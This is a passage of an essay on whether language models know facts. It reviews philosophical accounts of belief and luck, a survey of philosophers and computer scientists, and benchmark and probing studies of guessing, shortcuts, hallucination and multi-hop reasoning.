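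On this account, a model cannot meet the condition at all. Training on human writing has taught it to imitate the results of thought, but not to think. It therefore doesn't understand the language it produces, and believing a sentence requires understanding it. The argument depends mostly on the claim that models lack understanding. Pritchard refers readers to other authors for a fuller defence of that claim and acknowledges that some disagree with it.

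Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, reach a similar conclusion from the idea that models are tools. They argue that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic, because the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. They also argue that prediction can't produce an understanding of causes, which in their view people gain by acting on the world. Someone who sees lights on a wall repeatedly turn green, yellow and red can predict the next colour without realizing that a traffic light outside is producing them.

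The traffic light example shows that a predictor can do well without representing the cause, but not that predictors never represent it. If the record included power cuts and repairs, a system that represented the traffic light would predict better than one that had memorized the sequence. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue against the claim that a model knows nothing because it only predicts text, since we can't infer how a system works from the goal of its training. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet humans track the truth in at least some domains. A model might likewise track truth as a means of predicting text. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this a serious possibility but accept that it may turn out to be false.

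The same reply applies to the step from imitation to a lack of understanding, but not to the argument about tools. If serving other people's purposes is enough to rule out knowledge, nothing researchers find inside a model could count against that argument's conclusion.

### Four standards for finding a belief

There are established ways to find out what a person believes. One is to offer a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. Another is to pay for forecasts by a rule that rewards honesty. Under the Brier score, a person who announces a confidence of x in a claim receives

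1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true, and 1 − x² dollars if it is false

Someone whose real confidence is 0.7 can expect 79 cents for saying 0.7 but only 70 cents for claiming certainty. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that nobody can pay a model and it might not care about money anyway. They also thought there was little model behaviour to study, partly because models didn't plan over long periods. That is less true now that models carry out long tasks as agents.

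Researchers can see and alter everything inside a model, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose to look there for a representation of truth, meaning a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false and helps determine the output. They set four standards for such a representation, and a candidate can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires that the tags should mostly be right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs. Someone interpreting an unknown language likewise starts by assuming that its speakers are right about simple matters, such as whether it is raining, before turning to harder ones, such as monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but decided that reasonableness is harder to test and explains less of a model's success. The weakness of the accuracy requirement is that it has to be tested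 on settled facts, where "true" can't be distinguished from "true and easy to verify online" or "accepted by the scientific community".

To be coherent, a model that tags "Paris is in France" as true should tag the negation as false, and rewording the sentence should not change the tag. The tags should also extend to combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Testers can check coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" add up to 1. Coherence alone is too weak a standard, because tags that mark what most Westerners believe, rather than what is true, could also meet it.

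**Uniformity** requires that the same method of reading a model's internal truth tags work for cities, numbers and plants. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model might track truth by a different mechanism for each subject, but then researchers could not use the method to tell which claims it represents as true in a new subject.

**Use** requires the model to rely on the tag when it produces its output. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella out in the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it recommends a newspaper instead, they have evidence that it uses the tag. This is generally hard to check because the output depends on more than beliefs. A model that aimed to deceive would also do better with true beliefs.

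Suppose researchers study the model that names each country's most mentioned city, and find an internal mark on Paris, Tokyo and Sydney that determines its answers about capitals. The mark meets the standard of use and picks out the correct capital for most of the ten countries, but it might only record how often the text mentions a city. If the model has no other mark for truth, and this one doesn't help researchers read its views on numbers or plants, the standard of uniformity counts against calling the mark a belief. Using a probe to read it as a belief would be a case of an accident in the test.

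Alternatively, the model might have a general tag for truth, which it uses on every subject, and mention counts might only decide which city gets the tag. It would then believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia and, correctly but by luck, that Paris is the capital of France. Its representation of truth could still do well on all four standards if most of its other beliefs were true. So although the standards can reduce accidents in the test, the model's beliefs can still be true by accident, because a belief that is true by luck still counts as accurate.

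### Reliable but unsafe

Pritchard's second claim concerns the user's belief, so it doesn't depend on whether models have beliefs. To count as knowledge, the user's belief has to be safe, meaning that a belief formed in that way could not easily have been false. He argues that trustworthiness also requires safety, and that a good record doesn't guarantee safety. For example, a parachute that opens 99 percent of the time is reliable, but if a design flaw makes it nearly fail on every jump, few people who knew about the flaw would trust it. On his account, skydivers carry a second parachute so that they could not easily end up without an open one, and they would want it even if the first rarely failed.

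Lotteries show that a belief can be reliable without being safe. Suppose a ticket has one chance in ten million of winning. Someone who concludes from the odds that it has lost will be right 99.99999 percent of the time. A newspaper that misprints the winning number once in 100,000 draws is less reliable. Yet Pritchard holds that a reader of the newspaper can know that the ticket lost, while someone who only considered the odds can't. The second person's belief isn't safe, because it would have been false if a few balls had fallen differently. If a friend tore up your ticket because of the odds alone, you would complain that the friend didn't know it had lost.

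Pritchard applies this to AI hallucinations, in which a model states a falsehood as fact or invents a source. The model usually retracts the statement when the user objects. A confused expert would have been trying to get the answer right, and a liar would probably have stuck to the story. He concludes that the model shows what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference". It gives true answers by default because it has learned to imitate experts, but it also readily gives false ones. He adds that altering an image too slightly for a person to notice can turn a model's accurate description of it into a completely wrong one.

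The parachute example makes this step look stronger than it is. The parachute nearly fails on every jump, whereas hallucinations show only that some answers are wrong. Imagine two models that each answer the same 100 questions 100 times and get 9,900 of the 10,000 answers right. The first gets every question right 99 times and wrong once. Each of its correct answers is like a losing lottery ticket, because a slightly different draw would have changed the result. The second gets 99 questions right every time and one question wrong every time. Only the first resembles the parachute. Asking the same question repeatedly would show which model is which, but the overall score or a collection of hallucinations would not.

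Pritchard could reply that safety depends on the user's method. Someone who believes whatever the second model says could easily have asked the one question it gets wrong, and would have believed the answer. If neighbouring questions count as nearby cases, even this user's true beliefs are unsafe. But the same reasoning would make the newspaper reader's beliefs unsafe, since a reader who believes everything in the paper could easily have read one of its mistakes. The belief about the lottery result is safe only if the method is defined more narrowly, such as believing printed lottery results. The generality problem arises again here, because a user of the model could claim an equally narrow method, such as believing what it says about the capitals of large countries.

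A respected newspaper may still differ from a model, because readers have a fair idea of where the newspaper takes care, while a model's errors turn up, as Pritchard says, "in surprising ways". A user who can't tell which questions a model is likely to get wrong has no good basis for choosing the narrow method. This seems a better argument for his conclusion than the parachute example, but its strength depends on how predictable a particular model's errors are.

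Indifference to truth does little to show that a source is unsafe. A good thermometer is a safe source despite being indifferent to truth, while a conscientious expert may be an unsafe one if the subject is difficult. Retractions also show little about the original answer. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that the later stages of training make models better at telling users what they want to hear, and such a model might withdraw a true answer as readily as a false one. The images are more relevant, because the answer changes while the input stays almost the same. But researchers usually find such changes by searching for them, so the changes may not happen easily by chance.

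The conclusion is also narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it covers only people whose sole basis for a belief is a model's output. Pritchard accepts that a user who checks the answer against independent evidence can gain knowledge, and that later kinds of AI might be safe sources.

### Success without reasons

Yildirim and Paul take a more generous view in the article that Goddu and colleagues were replying to. They propose that models have "instrumental knowledge". Goddu and colleagues describe this as success at producing the next token in particular kinds of task, and object that psychologists use the term for what people and animals learn about the effects of their own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food.

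Success alone can't distinguish knowledge from luck, since a lucky answer is also a success. Requiring reliable success would exclude a blind guess, but not a model that names a country's most mentioned city when asked for its capital, which is a reliable rule for countries whose largest city is the capital. Yildirim and Paul's proposal might help, because they take good outputs as evidence that a model has inferred the structure of its task, and that this structure may reflect causes in the world. If knowledge required the right structure, the city-naming model wouldn't know even that Paris is the capital of France, because the seat of government plays no part in its rule. Success would then be only evidence of knowledge, and a tester would need another way to find out which structure the model had inferred.

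Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, accepts that models are reliable but denies that they have reasons. One person might accept the theorem that there are transfinite numbers, which are larger than every finite number, because mathematicians are generally right about such things, while another works through the proof. Only the second has what Hila calls reflective knowledge. On Hila's account, models have something closer to what Sosa calls animal knowledge, which comes from a reliable process and doesn't require a view about why the process is reliable. They can't evaluate evidence or explain why their answers are well founded, so they only pass on what people have already worked out.

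The last part of that description is out of date. Models have since produced new mathematical proofs that computers have checked step by step. A teacher judges whether a student understands a proof by asking for the steps and the reasons behind them. Someone could still deny that a model understands a proof it has written, but anyone who rejects the teacher's test for models needs to propose another.

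Hila sets Gettier cases aside as beyond the paper's scope, but neither kind of justification would exclude them. Henry's eyesight is reliable, and Smith could give good reasons for his belief, as could Zagzebski's doctor. A model with full access to its reasons could be right by accident in the same way, though a tester could at least check those reasons.

### Five definitions and 105 respondents

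Fierro and colleagues compared five definitions of knowledge, turned each into a condition on a language model, and surveyed philosophers and computer scientists. Respondents rated a plain-language version of each definition from 1 to 5. In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "disagreed" means 1 or 2.

| Definition and the philosopher credited | A model knows p if … | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
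|---|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | p is true, and the model believes p and whatever follows from it, and nothing that conflicts with it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief (Nozick) | p is true, the model believes p, and there is at least a partial rationale for p | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic (Williamson) | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
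| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | p is true, the model believes p, and only truthfulness motivates the cause of that belief | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Correct prediction (Austin) | the model probably has true beliefs, both in p and in its relevant consequences | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

The virtue definition came first among philosophers. Computer scientists supported it and justified true belief equally.

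The paper wrongly credits Nozick with the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. He replaced justification with the requirement that a belief track the truth. According to a footnote in the paper, Gettier challenged Nozick's definition in 1963, which was 18 years before Nozick published his theory. The mistake affects what the survey could find, because none of its five definitions mentions tracking, safety or reliability. A respondent who thought that knowledge must exclude luck had little to choose except the virtue definition. The "knowledge bank" also differs greatly from Williamson's view that knowledge is a basic mental state, so the 84 percent who disagreed may have been rejecting a view he never held.

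The first definition excludes isolated lucky guesses, though its name doesn't suggest this. Fierro and colleagues explain that Sartwell doesn't count a guess as a belief, because a belief has to belong to a system of related beliefs. For example, nobody can believe Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, without also believing something about primes. But the definition wouldn't exclude a system of beliefs about France that rested on counting mentions.

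The virtue definition, in the form given for models, doesn't exclude beliefs that are true by luck. Fierro and colleagues retell a case of Zagzebski's in which a conscientious judge finds a man guilty on fabricated evidence. Someone then secretly swaps him for the real killer, so the judge sentences the right man. Zagzebski denies that this is an act of virtue, because the judge's good conduct doesn't explain the success. But suppose the judge believes that the man now in the dock is guilty. The belief is true, and only a concern for truth led to it, so it meets all three parts of the condition in the table. To exclude it, the definition would have to require that a belief be true because of the believer's virtue.

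The survey also asked about models directly. Among philosophers, 54 percent said that models do not have knowledge now, and 11 percent said that they do. Computer scientists were almost evenly divided, with 31 percent saying no and 34 percent yes. The rest were undecided or found the question unclear. Both groups were more open to the possibility in theory. Among philosophers, 24 percent said that models could have knowledge and 33 percent said that they couldn't, compared with 55 percent and 21 percent of computer scientists. Most of the philosophers who said that models lack knowledge now did not hold that only humans can know things, since only 22 percent of philosophers denied that non-human entities can.

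These percentages come from small groups. Of the 105 respondents, about 53 called themselves philosophers and 38 computer scientists, so the 11 percent is about six philosophers, and the difference between 31 and 34 percent is about one computer scientist. Fierro and colleagues recruited volunteers through mailing lists and contacts at other universities, so the sample may not represent either profession. The answers date from 2024 and concern the models of that time.

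The survey gives some evidence about how people will read the word "knows". About half of the computer scientists accepted true belief as a definition of knowledge, and about half of the philosophers rejected it. When a computer scientist writes that a model knows a fact, they may mean only that it holds a true belief, but a philosopher may take the sentence to claim much more. A larger sample could measure this difference better.

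A survey of philosophers can show how popular a definition of knowledge is, but not whether a particular model meets it. Fierro and colleagues say that how to test a model for intellectual virtue is an open question. The survey also didn't ask respondents for their reasons. One philosopher may have answered "no" because they think models lack beliefs, and another because they think models' beliefs are too often lucky. Evidence about what happens inside a model might change the second philosopher's mind but not the first's.

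### When readers remember "thought" as "knew"

People's considered opinions about knowledge may differ from how they ordinarily use the word. *A Bayesian framework for knowledge attribution* (2015) reports three experiments that measured knowledge attribution indirectly. Participants read stories in which a character "thought" something, and the researchers counted how often participants later misremembered the word as "knew" or a near synonym. The more often this happened, the more strongly the story had brought the idea of knowledge to mind.

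The results depended on the kind of Gettier case. In the first experiment, participants did not treat a true belief as knowledge when it came from a counterfeit object, which misleads a person much as the disguised dog does. In the second, they did treat a true belief as knowledge when someone had intentionally replaced the evidence. In an invented example of the second kind, a woman believes there is a pen on her desk because she left one there. A colleague borrows it and puts another in its place, so her belief is still true, but not because of the pen she remembers.

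The third experiment used stories in which evidence was replaced by accident. Participants falsely remembered the word "knew" more often after these stories than after similar ones in which the belief was false. *A Bayesian framework for knowledge attribution* takes this as evidence that luck alone doesn't explain how people attribute knowledge, since luck should have disqualified these beliefs too. But the experiment compared these stories only with false-belief stories, so it doesn't show that participants treated the beliefs as full knowledge.

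Fake-barn cases are different because Henry is looking at a real barn. Most non-philosophers say that he knows it is a barn, so the two findings are compatible. Together they suggest that ordinary speakers tolerate some kinds of luck that many philosophers don't. If people judge models the same way, they might say that a model knows an official's name even if its developers had replaced the original source with another that gave the same name. But these experiments tested judgements about characters in stories, and people might apply stricter or looser standards to a machine.

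## Evidence from answers: guesses, rewordings and related questions

The simplest way to test whether a model knows a fact is to ask it one question and mark the answer. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) defined knowing this way in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. On their definition, a model knows that Dante was born in Florence if it correctly fills the blank in "Dante was born in ___". They wrote one sentence template for each relation, such as place of birth, and used it for every fact of that kind. The models they tested included BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in hidden words. They counted an answer as correct only if the model ranked the right word above about 21,000 others.

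On the largest set, which had 34,039 facts and 41 relations, the larger version of BERT scored 32.3 percent. A rule that ignores the subject and always gives the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0 percent. The gap was much wider for relations that pair each subject with one object, such as countries and capitals, where BERT scored 74.5 percent and the rule 1.8 percent. On dates of birth, BERT did slightly worse than the rule.

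Even a high score on capitals could come from how often names appear in the training text. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might not be succeeding "for the right reasons", because it could have learned which names tend to occur together. They also found that BERT did better on facts whose answer appeared often in its training text, but not on facts whose subject appeared often. A bias towards frequently mentioned names would produce this pattern.

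"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" describes a model's score as a lower bound on what it knows, since another wording might have brought out the right answer. Strict marking also lowered the score. BERT lost a mark for answering "Labour" instead of "Labor" as the party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes. But lucky answers raise the score, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound on what the model knows.

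### Correcting a score for guesses

Luck is easiest to estimate in a multiple-choice test. Suppose a model gets 70 percent of a set of four-option questions right. Let k be the share of questions it knows. If it guesses at random on the others, it gets a quarter of them right, so

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.70

which gives k = 0.60. Out of 100 questions, the model knows 60 and guesses on 40, and ten of the guesses are right. One in seven of its 70 correct answers is therefore a lucky guess.

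The formula assumes that the model always answers, that it either knows the answer or has no idea, and that it never picks a wrong option because it has learned something false. If these assumptions fail, the same 70 percent score means something different.

| What the model does when it doesn't know | Share of questions known | Lucky share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Picks at random among four options | 60% | 1 in 7 |
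| Rules out two wrong options and picks at random between the other two | 40% | 3 in 7 |
| Picks a wrong option every time, because it has learned something false | 70% | None |

The model that names each country's most mentioned city causes a different problem, because it never guesses at random. The same rule produced all ten of its answers, seven right and three wrong. If those had been four-option questions, the formula would have counted six of the right answers as known and one as a lucky guess. The correction removes only the effect of random guessing, so a model that follows any rule that does better than chance is credited with knowledge.

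### Educated guesses

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, found that BERT often relied on a rule of this kind. The smaller version of BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais. But it gave wrong answers for four other French-speaking actors: Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane. It seems to have based its answers on how the names sound. Jean is a typical French name, so this method gave the right answer for Marais, but it would have given the same answer if he had grown up speaking Dutch.

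To measure the effect, they removed questions in which a name hinted at the answer. They first dropped those whose answer was part of the subject's name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. For questions about people, they asked BERT where each part of the person's name was common, and dropped the question if the right answer was among BERT's top three answers. With these questions removed, BERT's score fell from 29.2 to 20.2 percent.

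Another version of the model, which received a vector computed from Wikipedia in place of the name, fell only from 29.1 to 28.2 percent. This suggests that BERT's drop was mostly due to the names rather than to the remaining questions being harder.

The filter discards questions that BERT might have answered from stored facts, since a model can have learned about Marais and also associate his name with France. It also leaves in any cue that nobody thought to remove. A model could still answer correctly about someone with an unhelpful name by guessing, for example, the most common language in its training text, though Poerner and colleagues regarded such an answer as sufficient evidence of factual knowledge.

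A more general check is to remove the subject altogether. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) compared a model's answers to full sentences with its answers to sentences such as "___ was born in ___". For most relations, the probabilities the model gave to answers in the two cases were closely correlated. The paper calls this "guided guessing" because the wording largely determines which answers are likely and the subject influences the choice only moderately.

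Researchers can run this check on any model. Fierro and colleagues mention a study of multi-step questions that excluded facts the model could still predict after an essential part of the input was removed. Excluding them is cautious, but it can discard real knowledge, because a model that can answer without the subject may still have relied partly on the subject when it was there.

### How often current models guess

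Current models have far more facts available than BERT had, but they still answer many questions when they should decline. The comparison firm Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a set of factual questions that a model may leave unanswered. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

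In autumn 2026 this rate was lowest for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 4 percent, and next lowest for Gemini 4 Carbon, at 11 percent. Accuracy, a separate measure, is the share of all questions answered correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Guessing can raise accuracy but never lower it, so the test also has a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

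Accuracy and net score can rank models differently. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68 percent and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22 of every 100 questions wrongly. Those 22 were among the 32 it did not answer correctly, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 70 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and its hallucination rate imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions. Fable 5.1 was therefore about nine points ahead on accuracy but eight points behind on net score.

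Some of the lead in accuracy could be luck, although nobody knows how often a guess succeeds when there are no options to choose from. If one guess in ten is right, 22 wrong guesses imply two or three lucky ones, and removing the lucky answers from both models' scores leaves Fable 5.1 with most of its lead. If one in four is right, they imply about seven, and the lead shrinks to about four points. Both estimates treat every wrong answer as a guess, but some are probably falsehoods that the model learned in training, and the hallucination rate doesn't separate these from guesses.

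A comparison of two OpenAI models provides weak evidence about how often guesses succeed. Using an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. If Sol's guesses had often been right, Astra should have lost some correct answers by guessing much less. Either Sol's lucky guesses were rare, or Astra knew enough additional facts to replace them.

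A model that declines when it is unsure will avoid many blind guesses, but it can still make confident mistakes. Suppose the capital-city model declined whenever its top city was less than ten mentions ahead of the runner-up. It would withhold "Rio de Janeiro" for Brazil, which is wrong, and "Madrid" for Spain, which is right. It would still wrongly answer "Istanbul" for Turkey, because Istanbul leads Ankara by 54 mentions.

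### Rewordings and negated questions

Repeating a question is a good way to catch random guesses. A model that picks at random from four options has only one chance in 64 of being right three times in a row. In the earlier example, the model guessed on 40 questions and got ten right by luck. If it had to answer each question correctly three times, it would get fewer than one right on average. This only works if the guesses are independent. A model that always picks option B will repeat its lucky answer, so the tester should also shuffle the options and reword the question.

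Rewording a prompt can show that a model's answer depended on the phrasing. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but names Hamburg when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) cites studies that found similar inconsistencies across paraphrases, languages, and singular and plural forms.

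A model that fails a reworded question may still have known the answer the first time, because the new wording may just be harder for it. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) raised BERT's score on the fill-in-the-blank test from 31.1 to 39.6 percent by searching for better wordings, and some of the gain presumably came from facts that the original templates failed to bring out. But a wording can also raise the score by favouring common answers. If most people in a test were born in London, a sentence that makes "London" more likely will do well whoever it is about. Testing the new wordings with the subject removed would help show how much of the gain came from favouring common answers.

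Negation is a harsher change, because the right answer should change too. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) added a negation by hand to each template or question, turning "Birds can ___" into "Birds cannot ___". A model that writes "fly" in both blanks has linked flying with birds but has not taken account of "cannot". The paper also put a misleading word in front of questions that BERT had answered correctly, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". The tests produced mistakes of both kinds, such as "Birds cannot fly" and "Birds can talk". These models are seven years old, so their mistakes are poor evidence about current models, but the method still works.

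None of these changes would show that the capital-city model's correct answers are lucky, because the luck depends on the country and not on the wording. The model could also handle negation consistently, denying both that Melbourne is the capital of Australia and that Lyon is the capital of France.

### The platypus and what follows from a fact

Another test is whether a model also gets the consequences of a fact right. The strictest definition of knowledge that Fierro and colleagues considered requires a model to believe everything that follows from p and nothing that conflicts with it. They tried this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, with the claim that platypuses are mammals.

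The model affirmed the claim. It also said that platypuses have fur, as mammals should. But it said that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. If we read these answers as strict claims, they contradict the first one:

No mammals lay eggs.
Platypuses lay eggs.
Therefore, platypuses are not mammals.

Fierro and colleagues concluded that the model doesn't meet the strict definition of knowing that platypuses are mammals. It does meet their predictive definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals and so rarely leads to a wrong prediction. They also counted the claim as a justified true belief, because the model could explain it step by step.

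The contradiction is not clear-cut, because in ordinary English "mammals do not lay eggs" can be a generalization with exceptions, like "birds fly". The model's explanation that platypuses lay eggs instead of bearing live young "like most other mammals" also allows for exceptions. Asking whether every mammal bears live young would have been a better test. Fierro and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they tried only one implied claim for each condition, and that a proper test would need a large sample.

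Even a real contradiction would not show that the model was right about platypuses by accident. Someone who learned from a zoologist that platypuses are mammals still knows it even if she carelessly says that no mammals lay eggs, as long as her belief doesn't rest on that mistake. In Lehrer's office case, Smith knew that someone in the office owned a Ford despite being wrong about Brown's car. Also, almost nobody would have knowledge under the strict definition, since nobody believes everything that follows from what they know.

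Entailment tests are better at detecting isolated answers. A model that has only memorized the sentence "Dante was born in Florence" may be unable to answer correctly when asked whether Dante was born in Italy, or which of several poets was born in Florence. These tests would often detect a correct guess too, because the model would also have to guess the related answers correctly.

But a wrong rule can lead to mostly true answers. If the capital-city model also has ordinary facts about cities, it can correctly answer that the French capital is on the Seine and has the Louvre. These answers depend on its choice of Paris, so they add no independent evidence about how it made that choice.

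### Shortcuts and potemkin understanding

Machine learning researchers call a rule like counting mentions a shortcut. It works on a test because the questions share some feature, and it fails where that feature is missing. In an early example, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found in 2019 that a model based on BERT relied heavily on fallible rules about sentence structure when judging whether one sentence follows from another. A model can do well at this task by answering yes whenever the two sentences share most of their words. This rule correctly gives "The senator left" as following from "The mayor and the senator left", but it also wrongly gives "The senator praised the mayor" as following from "The senator was praised by the mayor".

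A tester who suspects a particular shortcut can write questions on which it fails, but it is hard to know which shortcuts to suspect. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that experience with human students is a bad guide. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the error.

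They make this precise by treating an understanding of a concept as a function f that marks each possible example or definition as valid or invalid. The correct function is f*, and F is the set of functions that people actually have, including their misunderstandings. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that

if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers the keystone questions in S correctly must therefore understand the concept. But a model's function may lie outside F, so the model can answer them all correctly and still be wrong on other questions. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

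In the fake barn case, Henry's look from the road would have been enough for him to know he was seeing a barn if the district had no façades. Similarly, an exam score that is good evidence about a student can be poor evidence about a model, because the model might have produced its answers in ways that no student would.

To find out how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 percent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to classify examples of the concept, produce new ones and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. Experts wrote or labelled many of the examples, including, for the psychological biases, 40 texts from a Reddit forum.

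The models failed 40 percent of the time both when producing examples and when editing them. They misclassified about 28 percent of the examples, which is reported as a "potemkin rate" of 0.55 because the figure is doubled so that random answers would score 1. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme as required, and then correctly judged that they didn't.

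A second experiment tested whether models agreed with themselves. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged whether what it had written was an example. When the doubled scores are halved, GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 percent of cases and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1.5 percent. These contradictions are evidence that a model applies a concept differently from one task to the next. That fault is different from having a mistaken idea of the concept, because a model with a consistent but mistaken idea of slant rhyme would pass this test.

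A correct definition was weak evidence that these models could apply a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of mistakes they thought nobody who understood the concept would make, but they reported no human scores on the same tasks, so the results don't show that people would have done much better. Students sometimes recite definitions they can't apply, and people may reasonably disagree about whether a Reddit post shows a particular bias. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates aren't reliable estimates for current models.

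In a further analysis, Mancoridis and colleagues lengthened the test, requiring a correct definition and several correct classifications before crediting a model with the keystone. This only modestly improved the chance that the model would then answer ten more questions correctly. Getting all ten right is a demanding standard, since a model that is right 90 percent of the time would do so only about 35 percent of the time. Still, the extra questions did not reliably identify the models that could apply the concept.

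Longer exams also can't always show how a model arrives at its answers. Suppose someone gives the capital-city model a list of every country where the most mentioned city isn't the capital, along with the right answers. It will then name every capital correctly, however the question is worded. Another model might have learned each capital from texts about that country's government. The two would get the same marks on any quiz about today's capitals, even though the first still answers "Paris" only because Paris is the French city mentioned most often.

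## Evidence from reasoning: right answers reached through false steps

In Gettier's cases, a true conclusion rests on a false premise. Smith's true belief that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, for example, rests on his false belief that Jones will get the job. Grading only a model's final answers can't reveal this fault, because the answers are correct. A tester has to examine the steps, either by asking questions that require an unstated middle step or by having the model write out its reasoning and grading each step.

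### Two-step questions

Suppose someone asks a model which currency people use in the country where Beethoven was born. He was born in Bonn, in what is now Germany, but spent most of his life in Vienna, so a model might place his birth in Austria. It would still answer "the euro", which is correct because both countries use it. If we treat the model's middle step as a belief, this is a Gettier case, and the answer doesn't count as knowledge under the no-false-lemmas condition. Asking for the capital of the same country would expose the mistake, since the model would say Vienna instead of Berlin.

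A model can also be right with no middle step. The capital of the country where Édith Piaf was born is Paris, and a model could give that answer just because texts about Piaf often mention Paris, without identifying the country as France. The no-false-lemmas condition doesn't exclude this answer, because it involves no false step, but the same method would fail for a singer from Marseille. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025), which sorts the errors that models make on multi-step questions, has a separate category for correct answers that skip a required step.

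In 2024, researchers built large sets of two-step questions to study what happens inside a model when it answers without writing out the middle step. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) used 45,595 of them, each paired with a one-step version, to measure how often a model internally recalls the name linking the two steps when the prompt only describes it. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues built a set of 82,020 and tried to remove the questions a model could answer by a shortcut. One question asks for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". The performer is John Lennon, so the answer is Yoko Ono. To check for shortcuts, they gave each model two incomplete versions, "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is", and dropped the question if either one produced "Yoko Ono".

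This removed between 10 and 14 percent of the questions, depending on the model. Of the remaining questions that a model answered correctly, Biran and colleagues could read the middle name from its hidden states in only 46 to 75 percent. The other correct answers weren't necessarily lucky, because the hidden states may have contained the name in a form that their method missed.

A filter like this catches only the shortcuts that someone has thought of. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided the problem by training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts that no earlier text could have connected. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. These successes are strong evidence of two-step reasoning, but the failures are harder to interpret because a model may store facts from brief additional training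 differently from facts from its original training.

A model can know two facts and still fail to combine them. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on made-up facts, some of which also appeared in two-step training questions. The model learned all the single facts. It could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in the two-step training questions, but if it had seen that fact only on its own, its accuracy stayed near chance. So when a model answers both single questions and the combined question correctly, a tester can't assume that it combined the two facts to get the answer.

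*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports similar difficulty in larger models with ordinary training. The test gives three people's birth years, says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asks when one of those others was born. Models had to answer immediately, and a random guess would be right one time in three. Even with eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, the best models reached only about 50 percent. The usual correction for random guessing implies that they worked out the answer to a quarter of the questions and that half of their correct answers were lucky.

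Leading commercial models do better. The forum post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tests them on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning (a chain of thought, or CoT). Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of the two-step questions and 34 percent of the three-step questions correctly, while the much older GPT-4 managed 9.7 and 3.9 percent. All the models were at or near chance on four steps. Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini's reasoning, so the post uses a workaround and acknowledges a small chance that the model sometimes wrote out reasoning that was hidden from view.

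These questions make lucky answers unlikely. Hardly any text would connect Tesla with radon, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5 percent. The questions also expose most false middle steps, because a model that got Tesla's age at death wrong and used 87 would answer "francium". The exceptions are questions whose answers many subjects share, such as on what day of the month a Nobel laureate was born. A model that identified the wrong laureate would still be right about one time in 30.

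### Grading the steps that models write down

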